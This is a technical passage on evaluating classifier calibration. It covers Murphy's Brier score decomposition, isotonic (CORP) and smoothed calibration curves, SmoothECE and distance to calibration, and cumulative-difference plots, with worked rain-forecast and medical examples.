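An older decomposition, which Murphy published in 1973, is a special case. It applies to a forecaster who uses a limited set of scores. Suppose that the forecaster gives the score z_j to n_j of the n cases, that the event frequency among them is o_j, and that the overall event frequency is ȳ. Then

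Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − z_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

If the frequencies o_j never fall as the scores rise, the PAV algorithm leaves them unchanged, and the reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms equal MCB, DSC and UNC respectively. The frequencies in Hallenbeck's 1920 rain table never fall, rising from 18% to 100%. Taking each forecast as the midpoint of its range gives a Brier score of 0.1927 = 0.0034 − 0.0547 + 0.2440. Perfect recalibration would therefore have lowered his score by less than 2%.

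Murphy's formula works less well when most scores are distinct. If each of the eight forecasts is treated separately, the reliability term is 0.125 and the resolution is 0.25, the highest possible, because the observed frequency at each score is 0 or 1. Putting the forecasts into two bins gives 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875 instead of the Brier score of 0.125, because the formula ignores differences between scores within a bin. One attempt to correct this, by Stephenson and colleagues, adds two components to the formula.

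### Four forecasts at Niamey

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the decomposition to four sets of rain forecasts for the same 92 days.

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's 52 model runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Reference forecast ("extended probabilistic climatology") | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected model runs | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
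| Statistical forecast without a weather model ("Logistic") | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The uncorrected model runs had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. They contain some information about which days will be rainy, but their miscalibration raises the score by more than that information lowers it. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also lowered discrimination (DSC) from 0.044 to 0.030. Since DSC does not change when forecasts keep their ranking, the correction must have reordered some days. The corrected and Logistic forecasts are about equally well calibrated, and almost all of the difference between their Brier scores comes from discrimination.

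MCB is in squared units, so it is hard to compare with a gap on the diagram. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), a paper that extends CORP to other kinds of forecast, recommends taking its square root. For the four Niamey forecasts, the square roots are about 0.26, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.13.

### How the error compares with binning

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with binning on simulated forecasts from a perfectly calibrated classifier, so the true calibration curve was the diagonal. They drew scores from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a distribution that made high scores more common, and one that concentrated three quarters of the scores near 0. The scores could take 10 distinct values, 50 distinct values or any value between 0 and 1. The binned diagrams used either 5, 10 or 50 equal-width bins, or equal-count bins whose number grew like n^(1/6), n^(1/3)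 or n^(1/2). The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

CORP had the lowest mean squared error in every setting and at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the scores were unevenly spread and took many distinct values, as the scores of machine-learning classifiers often do.

In large samples with continuous scores, CORP's error shrinks like n^(−2/3), the same rate as binning with the best possible number of bins. It reaches this rate without tuning because the widths of the curve's flat stretches adapt to the data. If two neighbouring groups each cover a range of scores of width h, each contains about nh cases, and its observed frequency has a random error of about 1/√(nh). If the true curve has a steady slope, the groups' true frequencies differ by an amount proportional to h. As long as the random error is larger than this difference, the observed frequencies are often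 in the wrong order, and isotonic regression merges the groups. The error and the difference are equal when h is about n^(−1/3), which is also the best bin width. As with binning, the rate improves to 1/n for a forecaster with only a few distinct scores.

The simulated curves all rose steadily, which suits a method that assumes a rising curve. In further simulations modelled on real data, Dimitriadis and colleagues found one exception, a nearly horizontal true curve, for which a diagram with very few bins is slightly more accurate than CORP. Wide bins have almost no bias if the curve is flat, while the PAV algorithm still adds small steps caused by noise. But a diagram with so few bins does particularly badly for almost any other curve, and an analyst does not know in advance that the true curve is flat.

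### When the true curve falls

Dimitriadis and colleagues, like Roelofs and colleagues, consider it natural to assume that the true curve never falls. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) add in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* that a calibrated classifier's curve is the diagonal, which rises. Anyone who wants to show that a classifier is close to calibrated therefore already expects a curve without large falls. The assumption is less safe for a classifier that may rank cases wrongly, because a higher score can then go with a lower probability of the outcome.

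In one example, three models were fitted on US births from 2017 to predict whether a baby would weigh less than 2,500 grams, which happened in 8.1% of cases, and were checked on a million other births. One model treated the week of gestation as a continuous variable, while the other two divided it into four categories, which allows its effect to be nonlinear. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the calibration curve is nondecreasing only for the model with the continuous variable, and found the violation at predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%. Most predictions that matter to doctors are small, so ranking cases wrongly in this range is a serious problem.

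Isotonic regression draws a flat line where the true curve falls. One curve simulated by Dimitriadis and colleagues falls from 64% at a score of 0.30 to 36% at a score of 0.70, and rises on either side. With evenly spread scores and unlimited data, the fitted curve would be flat at 50% between scores of about 0.15 and 0.85. It would look the same as the curve of a classifier whose scores carry no information in that range. In their birth-weight study, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend treating long flat stretches as a possible sign of a falling curve.

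Their test can tell the two apart, but it needs a lot of data. For the curve that falls from 64% to 36%, it detected the fall in 14% of simulated samples of 1,024 cases, 81% of samples of 2,048 and all samples of 4,096. For a milder fall, from 54% to 46%, it detected the fall in only 16% of samples of 16,384. With a few hundred cases, the assumption can't be tested in practice, and plotting a binned diagram beside the CORP diagram is an easy way to look for a fall.

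### Judging forecasts with a curve fitted to their own outcomes

The PAV curve is the best nondecreasing fit to one particular set of outcomes, including their noise. The recalibrated values therefore usually fit those outcomes better than the original scores, even if the original scores were perfectly calibrated, and MCB includes the whole improvement as miscalibration.

In small samples, the effect can be as large as the quantity of interest. A calibrated forecaster who gave the eight scores in the example would have an average Brier score of 0.175, the mean of f(1 − f). The forecasts in the example have a better Brier score, 0.125, yet their MCB is 0.0625. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of the scores 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 exactly ten times, Murphy's reliability term averages about 0.017 through chance alone, and MCB is at most as large as that term. With 92 days at Niamey,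 the MCB values of 0.017 and 0.018 are therefore little evidence of miscalibration. The uncorrected model runs' MCB of 0.066 is harder to explain by chance.

*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) measured the bias on simulated data for 100,000 insurance policies, where the true miscalibration was 1.2274 thousandths. The method was the same, although the outcomes were claim costs instead of events. The difference between the original and recalibrated scores gave 1.2591, about 3% too high. Measuring the distance between each forecast and its fitted value, without using the outcomes again, gave 0.9934, about 19% too low. For the eight rain forecasts, the first method gives 0.0625 and the second gives 0.0375. The guide leaves open whether the true value generally lies between the two estimates.

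The ends of the curve are especially prone to overfitting. If the case with the lowest score is a dry day, the curve starts at exactly 0, and if the case with the highest score is a rainy day, it ends at exactly 1. The curve fitted to the eight forecasts gives a zero chance of rain for every score up to 0.3, based on three dry days. A calibrated forecaster who gave scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would see three dry days about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). The guide recommends merging the smallest bins at both ends with their neighbours, which reduces the overfitting but means the analyst again has a choice to make.

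Fitting the curve on separate data, or by cross-validation, would remove the bias from MCB. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accepts fitting and evaluating on the same data because it uses CORP for diagnosis, not for making predictions, which would require independent data. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, replace isotonic regression with a straight line. A line is less prone to overfitting, keeps MCB and DSC nonnegative, and allows tests of whether two forecasters differ in either. But it cannot show a curve that bends, so it suits the decomposition better than the diagram.

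### The number of steps, and recalibration

When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, the number of steps in the curve is limited, which also limits overfitting. A group of d cases can have only d + 1 event frequencies, from 0/d to d/d, and no two steps have the same height, so at most d + 1 steps can contain d cases each. A curve with as many steps as possible would use the smallest groups first. Using all the groups of up to D cases takes about D³/3 cases and gives about D²/2 steps, so the number of steps can grow no faster than n^(2/3), where n is the total number of cases. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues used this argument to prove that there are always fewer than 3n^(2/3) steps.

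Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound to about 0.88n^(2/3) in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. They did this by counting only fractions in lowest terms, since a group with two events in four cases has the same height as one with one event in two. For a thousand cases, this lowers the maximum from 300 steps to about 88. The constant cannot be improved, because they construct outcomes that reach the bound. With 18 cases, for example, the sequence 0, 1000, 100, 10, 110, 1110, 1 gives seven steps, with heights 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. Such sequences are contrived, and Rossellini and colleagues expect independent data to produce only about n^(1/3) steps, or around ten for a thousand cases. Their simulations support this.

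The bound is useful for isotonic recalibration, in which an analyst fits the curve on one set of cases and uses its heights to replace the scores of new cases. The new scores are calibrated by construction on the original cases, so their calibration there is not evidence that they will be calibrated on new cases. For new cases, the error on each step is the difference between the event frequency in the fitting data and the true frequency in that range of scores. If the curve has k steps, the expected calibration error is at most about √(k log n / n). Substituting n^(2/3) for k gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor.

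This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and outcomes, even if the true curve falls. In the simulated example with a flat stretch at 50%, the event happens in half of the cases that receive 0.5, so the new scores are calibrated, but they lose some of the information in the old ones. Methods that give every score its own corrected value cannot have a guarantee this general. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, is one such method.

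The bound shrinks too slowly to be reassuring in practice. Ignoring the logarithm, an analyst needs 64 times as much data to halve it, and at a million cases n^(−1/6) is still 0.1. If the number of steps grows like n^(1/3), as Rossellini and colleagues expect, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much data. Small calibration sets remain a concern. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes isotonic regression as more prone to overfitting on them than methods that assume a shape for the curve.

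Recalibration can also harm discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that a nondecreasing correction never reverses the order of two cases, so any cut-off on the new scores corresponds to a cut-off on the old ones. But a flat stretch turns different scores into ties. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) measured the effect for seven neural networks that sort images into 100 classes. Resin treated each class as a separate yes-or-no event and averaged the results. The table gives these averages multiplied by 100.

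| Recalibration method | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.677 | 77.0% |
| Isotonic regression, smoothed | 0.323 | 0.035 | 0.702 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the event frequency of a preset bin, almost eliminates miscalibration but destroys most of the discrimination. An analyst who looked only at calibration error would choose it. Isotonic regression roughly halves MCB, but the ties reduce discrimination enough to leave the Brier score slightly worse than before. Resin's smoothed version joins the middles of the flat stretches with sloping lines, which removes the ties and restores discrimination. It loses most of the improvement in calibration but has the best Brier score of the four.

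## Smoothed calibration curves

An isotonic curve rises in steps, but there is seldom a reason to expect the true probability of an event to jump at particular scores. Smoothing methods assume that cases with nearly equal scores have nearly equal probabilities. Unlike isotonic regression, they also allow the curve to fall. Some fit a single formula to all the cases, and others average the outcomes of cases with similar scores. Smooth curves are most common in medical research, where statisticians use them to check models that estimate a patient's risk.

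### Logistic recalibration

The simplest smooth curve has two parameters. Logistic recalibration works with log-odds, the logarithm of f/(1 − f), which are 0 for a score of 0.5 and run from minus infinity to infinity. It assumes that the log-odds of the event are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the score:

log(μ/(1 − μ)) = a + b · log(f/(1 − f))

A calibrated classifier has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain how to read other values. A negative intercept suggests that the scores are too high overall, and a positive one that they are too low. A slope below 1 suggests that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too moderate. Researchers often estimate the two numbers in separate regressions, as *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* does. The regression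 for the intercept holds the slope at 1, so the intercept shows only whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Researchers built it from 5,677 patients in Europe and America and then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63. At a predicted risk of 50%, where the log-odds are 0, that intercept gives an actual risk of about 26%. The slope alone would turn a prediction of 90% into 80% and a prediction of 10% into 20%.

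For the eight rain forecasts, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.87. The fitted curve turns a forecast of 0.4 into 0.32 and one of 0.1 into 0.02, which suggests the forecaster was too cautious. But the standard error of the slope is about 1.2, so its difference from 1 could easily be due to chance.

Two parameters cannot describe every kind of miscalibration. Unless the slope is exactly 1, the fitted curve crosses the diagonal only once between 0 and 1, so it cannot show a classifier that underestimates at both ends of the range and overestimates in the middle. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal. Suppose a classifier gives the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the event follows in 30%, 30% and 90% of cases. The scores are off by 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, yet the fitted intercept is 0 and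 the slope is 1 because the errors balance.

### Loess and spline curves

More flexible curves follow the data locally. Loess, or local regression, fits a regression around each point on the horizontal axis, giving nearer cases more weight. Its main setting is the span, the share of cases used in each regression. *Psychosocial markers of age at onset in bipolar disorder*, for example, used a span of 0.3 to check predicted ages for 305 patients, so each regression used about 90 of them. A spline joins polynomial pieces smoothly at chosen scores, called knots. Both methods assume that the true curve has no jumps and bends slowly enough for the chosen span or knots to follow it.

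Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that loess curves could reveal poor calibration when an overfitted model was applied to new patients. The curves were less effective at revealing a wrong link function, the formula that turns a model's weighted sum of predictors into a probability. The patterns were clearer in larger samples, for more common outcomes and for models with better discrimination.

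Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that a calibration plot must include a smoothed curve, and that grouped points may only supplement it. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. The smoothed curve was close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of 0.15, but fell below it for predictions above 0.2. Ten groups of equal size would have hidden most of this deviation, because nine of them contained only predictions below 0.2 and the tenth combined all the high risks into one point at about 0.4.

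The integrated calibration index (ICI), a smoothed-curve counterpart to binned ECE, is the average absolute difference between each prediction and the height of the smoothed curve at that prediction. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* defines E50 and E90 as the median and 90th percentile of the same differences. The heart-attack model had an ICI of only 0.017, although actual risks were 0.05 to 0.3 lower than predicted among patients with predictions above about 0.3, because there were few such patients. Riley and colleagues add that the model could still be useful, since doctors would treat patients at high and very high risk alike and the model was well calibrated between 0.05 and 0.1, where treatment decisions are more likely to change.

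### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing drops the local regressions and simply takes a weighted average of the outcomes. At any score t, the estimate is

μ̂(t) = Σ_i K(t, f_i) · y_i / Σ_i K(t, f_i)

The kernel K sets the weight of each case by its distance from t. The Gaussian kernel is the bell curve

K(t, f) = exp(−(t − f)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where σ is the bandwidth. A case at distance σ gets 61% of the weight of a case exactly at t, and a case at distance 2σ gets 14%. Unlike a bin, the window has no edges and moves along with t, so no case suddenly enters or leaves the average.

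The tails of a Gaussian kernel can extend beyond the 0 to 1 range of the scores, so Błasiok and Nakkiran use a reflected Gaussian kernel, which folds the parts outside the range back in. This is equivalent to adding mirror images of each case, so that a case at 0.1 also counts at −0.1, 1.9 and so on. Reflection reduces the bias near the ends but does not remove it. The reflected curve is symmetrical about each end, so it is always level there. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, it starts about 0.8σ above the diagonal at 0 and finishes about 0.8σ below it at 1.

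The table shows the smoothed curve for the eight rain forecasts at three bandwidths. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method, explained below, selects the middle one, 0.107.

| Score | Outcome | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.107 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
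| 0.7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A very small bandwidth averages each outcome only with itself, so the curve jumps between 0 and 1, as it does with eight bins. With a very large bandwidth, the curve flattens towards the overall event frequency, 0.5, and would look much the same for almost any forecaster. The middle curve gives 0.50 at scores of 0.4 and 0.6, like the isotonic curve, but instead of staying flat in between, it falls from 0.54 at 0.45 to 0.46 at 0.55.

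A larger bandwidth σ reduces noise but increases blur, as wider bins do. The estimate at t averages roughly nσ cases, so its variance shrinks like 1/(nσ). Away from the ends, if the scores are evenly spread, cases on either side of t offset each other, so the curve's slope adds no bias. The remaining bias comes from the curve's bend and is proportional to σ². The best bandwidth then shrinks like n^(−1/5) and the mean squared error like n^(−4/5), faster than the n^(−2/3) of binned bars. This advantage requires a smooth true curve and a well-chosen bandwidth.

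### Why exact ECE jumps

Błasiok and Nakkiran want the bandwidth to do more than give the best-fitting curve. They also want the diagram to come with a trustworthy measure of calibration error. The obvious candidate is exact ECE, the average of |μ(f) − f| over all the scores a classifier gives, without any bins, but a tiny change in the scores can change it greatly.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. A classifier that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the score changes to 0.501 for cases with the event and 0.499 for those without it, each score is 0.499 away from the event's frequency among cases with that score. The ECE is then 0.499, although no score moved by more than 0.001.

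The jump occurs because ECE compares each score with the event frequency among cases with exactly that score. When different kinds of case share a score, their errors cancel, but even a tiny difference between their scores stops the cancellation. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, in general, ECE is stable under small changes in the scores only if it equals the average distance between each score and the event's probability given everything known about the case. A calibrated classifier that ignores useful information fails this condition, so arbitrarily small changes to its scores can produce a large ECE.

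Binned ECE avoids the problem only when the bin edges happen to fall elsewhere. In the two-point example, an even number of equal-width bins puts an edge at 0.5 and gives a value near 0.5, while an odd number puts all the cases in one bin and gives a value near 0. Błasiok and Nakkiran produced a similar failure with scores spread across the range. They took a nearly calibrated classifier, raised the scores of cases with the event and lowered the others, none by more than 0.05. Binned ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

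### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's alternative, SmoothECE or smECE, lets errors cancel when they are close together, without fixed edges. It has four steps.

1. Compute each case's error, y − f, also called its residual.
2. For a bandwidth σ, smooth the errors with the reflected Gaussian kernel: h(t) = (1/n) · Σ_i K(t, f_i)(y_i − f_i).
3. Integrate the absolute value of h(t) from 0 to 1. The result is smECE_σ.
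4. Find the bandwidth at which smECE_σ equals σ. That common value is the SmoothECE.

A wider bandwidth lets more errors cancel, so smECE_σ never rises as σ grows. It therefore meets the rising line σ exactly once, and the fourth step always has one answer. A computer can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The values for the eight forecasts are as follows.

| Bandwidth σ | smECE_σ |
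|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.228 |
| 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 |

The SmoothECE is therefore 0.107. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the result approaches 0.30, the binned ECE with eight bins. As the bandwidth grows, the result approaches 0, the binned ECE with two bins, because the eight errors add up to zero. The rule sets the bandwidth between these extremes, so SmoothECE, like isotonic regression, has no settings to choose.

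Like MCB, SmoothECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so 0.107 does not show that the forecaster was miscalibrated. By a rough calculation, a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores typically has a SmoothECE of 0.3 · n^(−1/3), which is about 0.15 for eight cases and 0.03 for a thousand.

### Distance to calibration

σ is matched to smECE_σ because this gives a guarantee about the distance to calibration (dCE), which is the smallest average amount by which the scores would have to move for the classifier to be perfectly calibrated. In the two-point example, moving every score back to 0.5 is enough, so dCE is at most 0.001. The eight forecasts would be calibrated if 0.1 became 0, if 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 became one third, and if the forecasts above 0.5 changed in the mirror-image way. This moves the forecasts by 0.083 on average, so dCE is at most 0.083.

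Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

½ · dCE ≤ smECE ≤ 2 · √dCE

The left side holds because adding random noise of width σ to any classifier's scores and then correcting the noisy scores can make it calibrated. This moves the scores by at most smECE_σ + σ on average, which is twice the SmoothECE at the chosen bandwidth, where smECE_σ = σ. The right side holds because moving the scores by an average of d changes smECE_σ by at most (1 + 1/σ) · d. A classifier at distance d from calibration therefore has an smECE_σ of at most 2√d at a bandwidth of 2√d, so the crossing point is also at most 2√d.

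A measure is a "consistent calibration measure" if powers of dCE bound it from above and below in this way. This property is different from statistical consistency, the sense in which isotonic regression is consistent. SmoothECE has both properties, but a measure could have either without the other.

The guarantee is quite loose. A SmoothECE of 0.1 implies only that dCE is between 0.0025 and 0.2. A better proof could not remove the square root, because SmoothECE scales that way in the two-point example. The SmoothECE there is about 0.02, roughly twenty times the distance the scores need to move, and reducing that distance a hundredfold would reduce the SmoothECE only tenfold. SmoothECE is still far better here than the exact ECE of 0.499, because it goes to zero as the two scores approach each other.

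Błasiok and Nakkiran also show that a constant times 1/(σ₀ε²) cases is enough to estimate smECE_σ within ε at every bandwidth from σ₀ upwards, with probability at least two thirds. Keeping the same relative precision for a smaller calibration error means reducing ε and σ₀ in proportion, so by this bound an error one tenth as large requires a thousand times as many cases.

### The curve and the number

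The plotted curve smooths the outcomes y, while the calibration error is computed by smoothing the errors y − f. Błasiok and Nakkiran chose this difference deliberately. An average of outcomes always lies between 0 and 1, but a curve based on the errors would plot t plus the smoothed error at t, which can fall outside that range. For the eight forecasts, that curve would start at −0.12 on the left edge.

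Computing the calibration error from smoothed outcomes would cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier gives every case a score of 0.5 and half the cases are positive, so it is perfectly calibrated. Smoothing spreads the scores around 0.5, but the average outcome stays at 0.5 everywhere, so the curve is a horizontal line that leaves the diagonal on both sides. The average gap is about 0.8σ, which grows with the bandwidth σ. Smoothing the errors instead avoids this, because equal numbers of +0.5 and −0.5 errors at the same score cancel at every bandwidth.

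The two versions differ by at most 0.8σ, so at the chosen bandwidth the average gap in the plot is between 0.2 and 1.8 times the SmoothECE. For the eight forecasts, the average gap is about 0.08 and the SmoothECE is 0.107. A reader can therefore judge only the rough size of the SmoothECE from the plot, whereas they can find the exact value of binned ECE from a binned diagram.

Because the bandwidth is tied to the calibration error, a classifier with a SmoothECE of 0.1 keeps a bandwidth near 0.1 however many cases the analyst collects. The plot therefore never shows finer detail and does not converge to the true calibration curve. For a calibrated classifier, the bandwidth shrinks like n^(−1/3), the same rate as the best bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that their bandwidth is a compromise between estimating the curve and measuring the error. An analyst who has a large dataset and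 mainly wants the shape of a badly miscalibrated classifier's curve may do better with a narrower bandwidth.

### Four demonstrations

Błasiok and Nakkiran compare their diagram with a binned one, whose number of bins they chose by cross-validation, on four datasets:

- the top-class confidence of a neural network on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes
- forecasts of solar flares over 731 days, on 25.7% of which a flare of the required strength occurred
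- forecasts of rain in Tampere, Finland, on 346 days in 2003
- 1,000 artificial cases with a true curve that falls over part of its range

These comparisons illustrate the method but do not show that it is more accurate. Only the artificial dataset has a known true curve, and the comparison on that dataset is visual. The simulations of isotonic regression are stronger evidence for its accuracy.

The Finnish forecasts also show a limit of smoothing. The forecasters used only multiples of 10%, so each score can have its own bin. Smoothing would mix the outcomes of 20% days with those of 10% and 30% days for no benefit. Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge this limit and consider bins aligned with the scores a very reasonable choice for such forecasts.

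Their software, described on PyPI's *relplot* page, draws the curve thicker where scores are more common, which replaces the histogram under a binned diagram. A grey band around the curve shows uncertainty estimated by bootstrapping (randomly resampling the data).

### Smoothing the log-odds

Chidambaram and colleagues independently developed a similar measure. Their logit-smoothed ECE adds random noise to the log-odds of each score, converts the result back to a probability, and computes the ECE of these noisy scores. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the method needs no reflection. The smoothing is also finer near 0 and 1, which suits rare events. A bandwidth of σ in log-odds corresponds to about 0.25σ at a score of 0.5 but only 0.01σ at a score of 0.01.

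Logit-smoothed ECE does not jump when the scores change slightly, and its estimation error shrinks like 1/√(nσ), where σ is the bandwidth. The analyst has to choose σ, since the method has no equivalent of SmoothECE's rule of setting σ equal to the result. If σ shrinks as the data grow, but more slowly than 1/n, the estimate converges to the exact ECE under mild conditions on the log-odds, whereas SmoothECE is designed to approximate the distance to calibration.

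Chidambaram and colleagues use their measure to check whether the instability of ECE matters in practice, and do not claim that it is better than SmoothECE. In the two-point example, with 1,000 cases, binned ECE swung between about 0 and 0.5 as the number of bins went from 1 to 100, while the smoothed version stayed near 0 except at large bandwidths. For pretrained image classifiers tested on three standard image collections, however, binned ECE hardly changed with the number of bins and almost matched both smoothed measures. They compared three networks on the two smaller collections, and the choice of measure did not change which one looked best calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, likewise report a binned ECE of 0.0942 and a SmoothECE of 0.0944 for one ImageNet classifier.

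Image classifiers with thousands of test cases and widely spread scores are the easiest setting for binned ECE, so this agreement may not hold for small samples such as the 92 days at Niamey. The choice of method also matters more when scores cluster near a bin edge, as in the two-point example.

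## Plots of cumulative differences

Binning, isotonic regression and kernel smoothing all pool neighbouring cases, and each needs a rule for how far to pool. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) describes a plot that needs no such rule, because it sums the differences between outcomes and scores instead of averaging the outcomes. Miscalibration appears as the slope of the curve rather than as distance from the diagonal.

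### Slope as miscalibration

The plot takes four steps.

1. Sort the cases by score, from lowest to highest.
2. Compute each case's error, y − f.
3. For each rank k, add up the errors of the first k cases and divide by n, the total number of cases: C_k = (1/n) · Σ_{j≤k} (y_j − f_j).
4. Plot C_k against k/n, starting from a height of 0 at the left edge.

Take any two points on the curve, at ranks i and k. Their heights differ by the sum of the errors of the cases between them, divided by n. Their horizontal distance is (k − i)/n. In the slope, the two n's cancel:

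(C_k − C_i) / ((k − i)/n) = average of (y − f) over the cases in between

The slope over a stretch of the curve is the event frequency minus the mean score there, which a binned diagram shows as the gap between a point and the diagonal. The scores were too low where the curve rises, too high where it falls, and calibrated where it stays level. Apart from random variation, the slope equals the average of μ(f) − f over the stretch.

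The height of the curve at a given score mostly reflects errors at lower scores. If the lowest tenth of the scores are 0.2 too low and the rest are calibrated, the curve climbs to 0.02 over the first tenth of the plot, then stays near that height to the right edge. Its distance from zero there does not mean that the high scores are miscalibrated. The final height is the overall event frequency minus the overall mean score.

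### The eight forecasts and the triangle

For the eight rain forecasts, the curve is as follows.

| k/n | Score f | Error y − f | Height C_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.0375 |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.075 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.0375 |
| 0.875 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |

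This curve contains the gaps of all the binned diagrams. The straight lines from the start to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the end are both level, which matches the two-bin diagram, where the forecaster looked perfect. Lines joining every second point have slopes of −0.15, +0.15, −0.15 and +0.15, the gaps of the four-bin diagram.

To judge whether such movements mean anything, a reader needs to know how far the curve would wander by chance. If the scores are calibrated, each error has a mean of 0 and a variance of f(1 − f). When the cases are independent, the variances add up, so the final height has a standard deviation of

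σ = √(Σ f(1 − f)) / n

Earlier points have smaller standard deviations because they are sums of fewer errors. Tygert draws a triangle at the origin whose height above zero is σ, as a scale for the rest of the plot. Tygert (2021) makes the triangle twice as tall in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*.

For the eight forecasts, Σ f(1 − f) is 1.40 and σ is 0.148. The curve never moves more than 0.075 from zero, about half the height of the triangle. If the same eight scores came from a calibrated forecaster, the curve would move further than that from zero 89% of the time, so the data give no evidence of miscalibration. Miscalibration would be hard to detect with these forecasts, because the scores would have to be about 0.3 too high or too low throughout for the curve to end two triangle heights from zero.

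### Tygert's simulations

Tygert compared the plot with binned diagrams on simulated data with known true curves, using 10,000, 1,000 and 100 cases. There were three designs.

When the scores were evenly spread and the miscalibration changed steadily with rank, every plot worked well for the two larger samples. With 100 cases, the binned diagrams became hard to trust. The cumulative plot still showed about the right miscalibration for scores below 0.2 and above 0.8, and the triangle showed there was too little data to judge the scores in between.

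In another design, most scores were low and the true curve lay above the diagonal, except in a narrow calibrated notch around 0.25. The binned diagrams and the cumulative plot both worked well enough, but readers had to compare binned diagrams with different numbers of bins to avoid being misled. With 100 cases, the cumulative plot showed significant miscalibration on both sides of the notch, from about 0.1 to 0.23 and from 0.27 to 0.6.

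The remaining design had mostly high scores and a true curve with complicated oscillations. Equal-count bins showed some of the oscillations, and the cumulative plot showed more.

Tygert judged all these plots by eye and found the cumulative plots only mildly more informative than binned diagrams in the simplest design. He concluded that the choice between them may come down to convenience and personal preference.

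### Two summary numbers

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral, Tygert and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to reduce the curve to a single number, each called an "empirical cumulative calibration error" (ECCE).

- ECCE-MAD is the maximum absolute deviation, the curve's greatest distance from zero.
- ECCE-R is the range, the curve's highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting height of 0.

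For the eight forecasts, both are 0.075.

ECCE-MAD and ECCE-R adapt older statistics for comparing probability distributions. ECCE-MAD corresponds to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. ECCE-R corresponds to the Kuiper statistic, which adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. Both measures use the running totals of the outcomes and of the scores as the two curves.

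The range is the largest total error over any run of consecutive cases, divided by n. Binned ECE, by contrast, adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls between bin edges. Tygert slightly prefers the range because, unlike the maximum deviation, it does not depend on where the summing starts (for example, at the highest score instead of the lowest). The range is always between one and two times the maximum deviation.

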